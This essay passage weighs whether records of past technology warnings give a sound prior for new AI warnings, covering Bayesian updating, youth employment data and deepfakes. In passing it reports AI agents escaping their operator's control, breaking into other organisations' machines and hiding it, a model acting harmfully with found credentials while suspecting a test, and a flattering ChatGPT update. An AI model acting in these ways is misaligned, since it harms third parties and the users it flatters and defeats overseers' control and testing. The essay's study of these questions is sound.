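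The warning that AI systems would attack real machines without being asked to has come true, though the damage so far has been limited. Anyone who checked the warning in 2018, ten years after Omohundro wrote, would have found no evidence for it.

### Jobs for young workers

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The five-year mark is still more than three years away.

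In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is a relative figure. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of the results, reports that young people's employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, while in the other jobs it had grown by about 10% (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). So roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the other jobs. The gap had widened from 15% a year earlier, mainly because employers were hiring fewer young people, and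 it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them.

High interest rates now look like a weaker explanation for the gap than they did in 2025, when the paper's first version came out and economists at Google blamed them, according to Fortune (2026). The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for rates and remote work or leave out technology firms. Education is a stronger alternative explanation, because the gap shrinks when they account for it. Some of the divergence also began before many people used generative AI, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data.

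SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so something else probably contributed at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and can't establish how much of the change AI caused.

It is too early to tell whether Amodei's warning was right. The first of the one to five years he gave passed without anything like the job losses he described. A more modest warning, that AI would first hurt people starting their careers, matches the data so far, but whether AI is the cause is still disputed.

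### Loss of human control

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks, traces scientists' warnings about loss of control to Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1966. Turing wrote that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Neither his warning nor Wiener's had a deadline, so both are undecided and could stay that way indefinitely.

The incidents of 2026 are only weak evidence for Turing's warning. He was writing about machines that people could not stop, and OpenAI regained control of the several hundred agents it had lost control of for some days. But some steps along the way can be checked. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, METR published a progress report that rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how much it did to hide this. If agents became much more capable over the next several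 years while both ratings fell, that would count against the warning.

Good results on tests of this kind would be less reassuring than they look, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. In one simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 had what looked like login details for a public software registry. It took potentially harmful actions in about half of the runs, and in a third of cases it suspected that it was in a test.

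### Harms that few people watched for

A list that starts from famous warnings leaves out the opposite error, a hazard that the warnings missed. In the best-known warnings about deepfakes, politicians and journalists worried about elections, but the technology was already doing more harm through pornography made without the subject's consent. The security company Deeptrace reported in 2019 that such pornography made up 96% of the deepfake videos it had found online, and that all the subjects were women. The United States had no federal law requiring websites to remove these images until 2025.

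People also warned early that chatbots could harm their users psychologically. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief contact with it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether the new chatbots would trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. Neither warning much influenced how companies designed their products. By the end of 2025 several families had sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of relatives, some of them teenagers, who had confided in chatbots at length.

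In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many the chatbot had harmed, but with so many users even a small effect could reach many people.

In April 2025, OpenAI also disregarded a warning from its own testers when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later conceded that signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack could have led it to respond earlier.

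## What prior the reviews support for a new AI warning

The four main reviews of past warnings do not establish what prior to give a new warning about AI. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. Three of the reviews lead to figures anywhere between 0% and 87.5%, and the fourth leads to no figure.

### The four lists compared

| Review | Who drew up the list | Rule for inclusion | What counted as false | Result | What the result estimates |
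|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Environment Agency | The Agency's editors and advisers | Mostly well-known hazards with ignored warnings | Not applicable | 34 case studies | No probability |
| Hansen and Tickner | The reviewers, mostly from critics' books | Someone had called the case a needless rule or scare | Officials acted, and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk was absent | 4 of 88 false | Share of accusations of needless regulation that hold up |
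| Mazur | Lawless's team, from more than 200 episodes | Public controversy over a technology, 1948–1971, about health | Later research did not support the warning | 18 of 31 true | Share of publicised health warnings that were true |
| Green and Armstrong | The two authors, from 71 nominations | Alarm that they thought resembled the one over climate | The predicted harm didn't arrive, or the remedy did more harm | 0 of 26 true | Share of chosen analogies that were true |

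Only two of the results, Mazur's and Green and Armstrong's, are shares of warnings. Hansen and Tickner's 4 out of 88 is a share of complaints about warnings and rules, so the other 84 warnings weren't necessarily right. In 43 of those cases, the complaint failed because scientists hadn't settled the question or no regulator had acted.

Mazur's list is the best of the four for this purpose, but it is narrower than he first planned. A summary of his research grant on Grantome, a grant-listing website, describes more than 40 case studies of public warnings from 1947 to 1973, which he planned to reassess with hindsight. The book has 31, all about health. If he dropped ten cases, the share of true warnings in the larger set could be anywhere from 44%, if all ten were false, to 68%, if all ten were true. Any he dropped because they weren't about health would be more like most AI warnings than the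 ones he kept.

### Three starting probabilities

Mazur's 18 out of 31 gives a starting probability of 58% that the hazard in a publicised warning is real.

Green and Armstrong's zero out of 26 is harder to use, because anyone who took it literally would start at 0% and no evidence could then change their mind. A common solution is to find the highest true share that would still leave a 5% chance of drawing 26 failures in a row. If p is that share, then (1 − p)²⁶ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 11%. (The 13% limit mentioned earlier comes from a two-sided interval on the same data.) Because 11% is an upper limit, using it as the prior is generous to the people who warn. An old rule of thumb for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 out of 28, or about 4%.

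Both figures rely on Green and Armstrong's scoring, which judged each alarm by its forecast. At least nine of their 26 alarms concerned real hazards, so scoring each alarm by whether its hazard was real would give a prior of 35% or more from the same list.

One can also derive a starting probability from the 88 accusations, and it is very high. Hansen and Tickner coded 28 cases as real risks and four as false positives, so 28 of the 32 settled cases, or 87.5%, were real. They never offered this as a base rate of true warnings, and it isn't one. The cases came from people who were trying to find foolish scares, which should make the real share too low. But the coding rules make it too high, because they were much stricter about calling a case false than about calling it real. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false would alone lower the share from 87.5% to 65%. Nobody knows which bias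 is larger, so the figure could be too high or too low.

### What evidence does to each starting point

The calculation below is illustrative. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Mazur's 58% is odds of 18 to 13, or about 1.4. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence are the odds before it multiplied by its likelihood ratio:

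odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90% of real hazards and 9% of imaginary ones, so that a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. Starting from Mazur's figure, a positive result raises the odds that a hazard is real from about 1.4 to about 14, or a probability of 93%. Starting from 10%, roughly Green and Armstrong's ceiling, the odds rise from 1/9 to 10/9, or 53%. Starting from 87.5%, they rise from 7 to 70, or 99%.

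| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Start at 10% | Start at 58% | Start at 87.5% | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (points to safety) | 1% | 12% | 41% | 40 points |
| 1 (no information) | 10% | 58% | 87.5% | 78 points |
| 2 | 18% | 73% | 93% | 75 points |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 99% | 46 points |
| 100 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% | 8 points |

The choice of list matters most when the specific evidence is weak. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who trusts Green and Armstrong would think the hazard unlikely, while someone who trusts Mazur would think it likely. With a ratio of 100, they would nearly agree. People argue about priors mainly when the evidence is weak, so the lists have the most influence in disputes where choosing between them is hardest to justify.

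The likelihood ratio is also a judgment. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) responds to some well-informed people who say that governments are badly unprepared for a pandemic. The blogger says he would expect to hear such complaints however well or poorly the authorities were doing. If he's right, the complaints have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how prepared governments are. The same may be true of much of the commentary on AI, both alarmed and reassuring.

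A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Mazur's warnings had already reached the national press, usually with some evidence, such as a study in rats or a doctor's reports, so his 58% applies to warnings that have some support. Suppose the evidence for a typical warning on his list had a likelihood ratio of 5. A new warning whose evidence has a ratio of 10 is only twice as well supported, so its odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by 2, not 10, which gives 73% rather than 93%. Starting from a base rate for expert-endorsed warnings and then counting experts' endorsement of the new one would be the same mistake.

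### A real hazard and an exaggerated warning

These probabilities don't measure the chance that a warning overstates the harm. Mazur would have counted the same 18 true warnings whether every one had overstated the harm tenfold or understated it.

The 13 warnings Mazur judged false don't set a minimum for how many were inflated, because a careful person can be wrong, as with the label on saccharin. So anywhere from none to all of the 31 warnings he reviewed could have been inflated. Green and Armstrong's scores come a little closer to identifying inflated warnings, but they don't separate an unreasonable forecast from an unlucky one.

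Ignoring exaggeration can distort an estimate more than choosing the wrong list of past warnings. Suppose someone warns that a technology will kill a million people. Raising the probability that the hazard is real from 58% to 87.5% multiplies the expected number of deaths by about 1.5. If such warnings usually overstate the toll tenfold, correcting for that divides the expected number by ten.

People who report a warning can also exaggerate how many experts share it. In *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy describe the fears of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Bayesian Investor thinks they present his ideas fairly well, but disputes their claim that nearly every expert expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within 70 years. Bayesian Investor says fewer than half do, and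 suggests that Clarke and Eddy confused an intelligence explosion with AI merely reaching human level.

### How to measure inflation

A study of inflation would compare claimed harm with observed harm. For each warning, the researchers would need to record:

- the exact claim and its date, with the kind of harm, its size, the deadline and any stated probability;
- the lowest and central estimates as well as the highest;
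- any condition, such as "if nothing changes";
- the harm that followed by the deadline, in the same units;
- what people did about the warning, and how much harm there would probably have been otherwise;
- what the evidence supported at the time, as judged by people who don't know the outcome.

The inflation factor is the claimed harm divided by the observed harm. For the human form of mad cow disease, the top of one range was 136,000 deaths and the observed toll in Britain is 178, a factor of about 760. Using only that figure is unfair to the scientists, because the top of a range isn't a forecast, so the researchers would need the central estimate too. They should also report the median factor rather than the average. If nine warnings were exactly right and a tenth had a factor of 760, the average would be 77 but the median would be 1. Warnings followed by no harm have no factor and need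 a separate count.

In the trial of novices in biology, how well the experts did depends on which forecast is checked. They clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed but may not have overestimated how much AI would help them. A study that recorded only one of these forecasts could therefore give a wrong impression of the experts' accuracy.

Many warnings about AI give a probability rather than a death toll, and a single outcome can't refute a probability. Researchers would have to group the warnings and check whether, for instance, harms given a 10% chance happened about one time in ten. If the true rate were 5%, they would need roughly 240 separate warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the exaggeration at the usual 5% significance level, and no such collection exists for AI.

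The researchers would also have to sample estimates that never became famous. Suppose ten teams make honest estimates of a danger, some too high and some too low, and newspapers report the highest. The published figure will usually be too high even though nobody exaggerated. Green describes a similar effect on readers. He thinks they tend to ignore how unlikely a disaster is if someone describes it vividly. Researchers who took their claims from headlines would blame the forecasters for errors that journalists and readers had added.

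### Whether the record carries over to AI

People who work on AI often say that it is unlike anything before it. In their testimony on climate forecasts, Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of reasoning common but illogical, because people can always claim that their situation is too new for past cases to apply. Their caution is fair, but it doesn't mean that every past case is informative. The differences between AI and the older hazards can be checked one at a time.

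The most obvious difference is the type of harm. In all nine of Mazur's cases that Resources for the Future names, the alleged danger was bodily injury from a substance or radiation. Toxicologists had methods for investigating such claims, and harm usually rose with the dose. The fear that chatbots trigger delusions fits this pattern quite well, since a product reaches many users and may injure a few. Fears about unemployment or hacking fit much less well, and the fear that AI systems will take control from people doesn't fit at all.

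The possible size of the harm differs too. Gelman thinks small events can help estimate the chance of large ones, but only if the model explicitly includes the step from small to large. Suppose AI agents caused 100 incidents costing over $1 million and ten costing over $10 million. Extending the pattern would suggest one over $100 million, but this works only if large incidents are bigger versions of small ones. Losing the ability to switch off a system might be a different kind of event, and then no number of small incidents would give its probability.

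Warnings about AI are also harder to judge because the models change so quickly. DDT was the same molecule in 1962 and in 2004, so Mazur could use 40 years of research to judge the original warning. AI companies replace their models within months, and most people have stopped using a model by the time anyone has good evidence about it. A base rate of true warnings is sound only if reviewers judge the same thing that people warned about. With AI, a reviewer has to decide how many generations of models a warning covers, and that choice could change the verdict, as with GPT-2.

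Reversibility matters as well, but more for deciding how to respond to a warning than for judging whether it is true. Hansen and Tickner conclude that governments should plan to re-evaluate their decisions so that they can reverse them. They also advise particular care with new technologies introduced on a large scale, because of dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, but a company that lets people download a model can't take the copies back. Waiting for more evidence is therefore riskier with the downloadable model, but this is no reason to start from a higher probability that a warning about it is true.

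Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who build it. Mazur mainly compared scientists with officials or citizen advocates, so the comparison gives no rate for manufacturers who warn about their own products. Green argues that people promote environmental alarms partly to advance their careers and fortunes, and critics of AI companies suspect the same of them. If a company would issue a general warning about 60% of dangerous systems and 40% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise Mazur's 58% only to about 67%. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity exposed it to lawsuits and regulation, and it had little reason to send them if nothing had happened. Specific admissions like these deserve more weight than a general warning, but only as evidence that the incidents occurred, since they don't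 show how accurate the company's forecasts are.

The old cases differ most from warnings about AI systems that nobody has built. Most of the products in Mazur's named cases were already on the market or in wide use. Someone who warns about a future AI system is predicting both that it will be built and that it will be dangerous, and Mazur's figure could apply at most to the second prediction. If there were a 50% chance of anyone building the system by the stated date, Mazur's 58% would fall to 29%. Green's abstract opens with a related contrast between a beach patrol that has sighted a shark and an alarm about what will happen in 100 years. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is like the sighted shark because it has already happened. Turing's expectation that machines would take control is still a forecast, and a list of dangers already sighted can't show how often such forecasts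 come true.

Two of the four regulatory false positives, swine flu and corn blight, were forecasts that a disease would return in force. This may suggest that forecasts go wrong more often than claims about products in use, but two cases are far too few to rely on.

### Mazur's marks applied to AI

Mazur's two main marks of a true warning are that it comes from ordinary scientific research and that it is isolated in the news. He hoped they would help people judge new warnings. The table applies both marks to claims about AI whose outcomes appeared in the previous section.

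| Claim | Ordinary research at a scientific institution? | Isolated in the news? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will misuse GPT-2 (2019) | Partly: a company's research laboratory, but the misuse was a guess | Debatable | Not borne out |
| People will misuse later models more (2019) | The same | Debatable | Borne out |
| Deepfakes will swamp the 2024 elections (2023) | Partly: a university scientist, but speaking to a reporter | No | Not borne out |
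| AI systems with goals will break into other machines (2008) | No: an argument without an experiment, by a researcher at his own company | Yes | Borne out |
| AI may help many more people to carry out biological attacks (2023) | No: a company head's testimony | No | Undecided |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs (2025) | No: a company head's interview | No | Undecided |

The two claims about misuse of language models are the hardest case for the marks. The same company made both in the same year, and the marks depend only on who gave a warning and when. The claims therefore get the same rating on both marks, though one was wrong and the other right.

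The marks can also contradict each other. Omohundro's 2008 argument about AI systems breaking into other machines fails the source mark and passes the isolation mark, and it came true. It lies outside the group of warnings Mazur studied, because he didn't take his cases from specialist papers and this one reached few newspapers. But a reader can always excuse a failure of the marks this way, which is a reason to settle the rules before looking at the outcomes.

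It is also unclear how strictly to apply the source mark. Etzioni, who expected a "tsunami" of election misinformation, works at a university. The mark wrongly favoured his warning if a university post is enough, but correctly counted against it if the warning itself has to report research, because he was giving a journalist his opinion and said so. The strict reading is closer to what Mazur found, as Resources quotes him describing reports of "normal scientific research". It is also more useful for AI, where one person may publish a careful experiment and make a sweeping prediction in the same week.

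The strict reading is still difficult to apply to AI because the recognised scientific institution may also be the manufacturer, a problem Mazur seldom faced. A university laboratory could buy DDT and feed it to birds, but outsiders usually can't study the most advanced AI models properly without help from the companies that make them, and those companies employ many of the leading researchers. A better test for AI is probably whether a warning comes with an experiment or data that outsiders can check. The payroll study of young workers meets this test and Amodei's forecast about their jobs does not, though the forecast could still be right.

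Clarke and Eddy score the warning itself, the person giving it, the decision makers and the critics. Bayesian Investor tried this method on the early warnings about Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose investment fund was a huge fraud. The person giving the warning scored high, the decision makers moderate, and the warning and its critics low. He concluded that the method would have given this true warning fairly low priority. He then began to apply it to several other warnings, including one about underdiagnosed thyroid disease and a joke warning about "dihydrogen monoxide", which is water, and answered "maybe" to each.

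He counted the warner's off-putting personality as one of the signs in favour of the Madoff warning. Such people might have trouble getting a hearing, but many people with false warnings are off-putting too. The sign may therefore explain why officials ignored a true warning without helping anyone recognise the next one.

Green and Armstrong's list doesn't show what distinguishes accurate warnings from false ones either. They judged that none of the 26 alarms was based on scientific forecasting methods and that none of the forecasts was accurate. With no alarm that used better methods and none that came true, the list can't show that better methods would have produced more accurate warnings.

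### A weak prior or none

The best argument for using the record is that people will otherwise start from something worse, such as whether a warning sounds like science fiction or whether they like the person giving it. Armstrong and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts and report that the experts' many political and economic forecasts were no more accurate than those of novices or simple models. Forecasts about AI may be no better. If so, confident reassurances deserve as much doubt as confident alarms, which makes a modest starting point between the extremes more attractive.

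Such a prior should be weak enough for a little direct evidence to overturn it. One way to express this is to start at 50% and treat that figure as if it came from only four earlier cases, two of them real hazards. The share of warnings that concerned real hazards was 58% in Mazur's review and 35% in Green and Armstrong's, so 50% lies between them. With so few imaginary cases behind it, the prior is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 91%.

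If someone then checked ten comparable AI warnings, chosen without regard to outcome, and found two real hazards, the estimate would fall to 4 out of 14, or 29%. With Mazur's 31 cases at full weight, it would be 20 out of 41, or 49%, because the old health warnings would outnumber the new AI warnings three to one. The weak prior is better here because ten warnings about AI should count for more than 31 about sweeteners, X-rays and weedkillers.

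The first argument against taking a prior from these lists is that their results range from 10% to 87.5%, so a person could pick a figure to support almost any conclusion. Hansen and Tickner also found few parallels among their four false positives and concluded that "each risk is unique, as is the science and politics behind it". If four needless precautions had so little in common, the record of chemicals and medicines is a poor guide to AI. According to Resources, Mazur himself conveys that odds aren't a reliable guide to specific cases. This objection is weaker, because insurers use odds profitably without knowing which house will burn down. But they can do so only because the houses they insure resemble the ones they have counted. Many warnings about AI lack that resemblance to the past warnings on these lists.

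Some AI warnings resemble the listed cases more than others. The weak prior seems reasonable for a claim that a product already in use is harming some of its users, as with chatbots and delusions. It is harder to justify for warnings of mass unemployment, and none of the lists supports a numerical prior for warnings that humans will lose control of AI. None of them supports a prior that any of these warnings is exaggerated.

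Someone who rejects all the lists still needs a prior, but can calculate how much the choice matters. To reach a 50% probability, a person who starts at 10% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, and a person who starts at 1% needs a ratio of 99. The second person needs a ratio of only about 5 to reach 5%, which would justify many cheap precautions. The two can then discuss whether the evidence on AI is that strong, rather than argue about past warnings such as those on coffee and asbestos.
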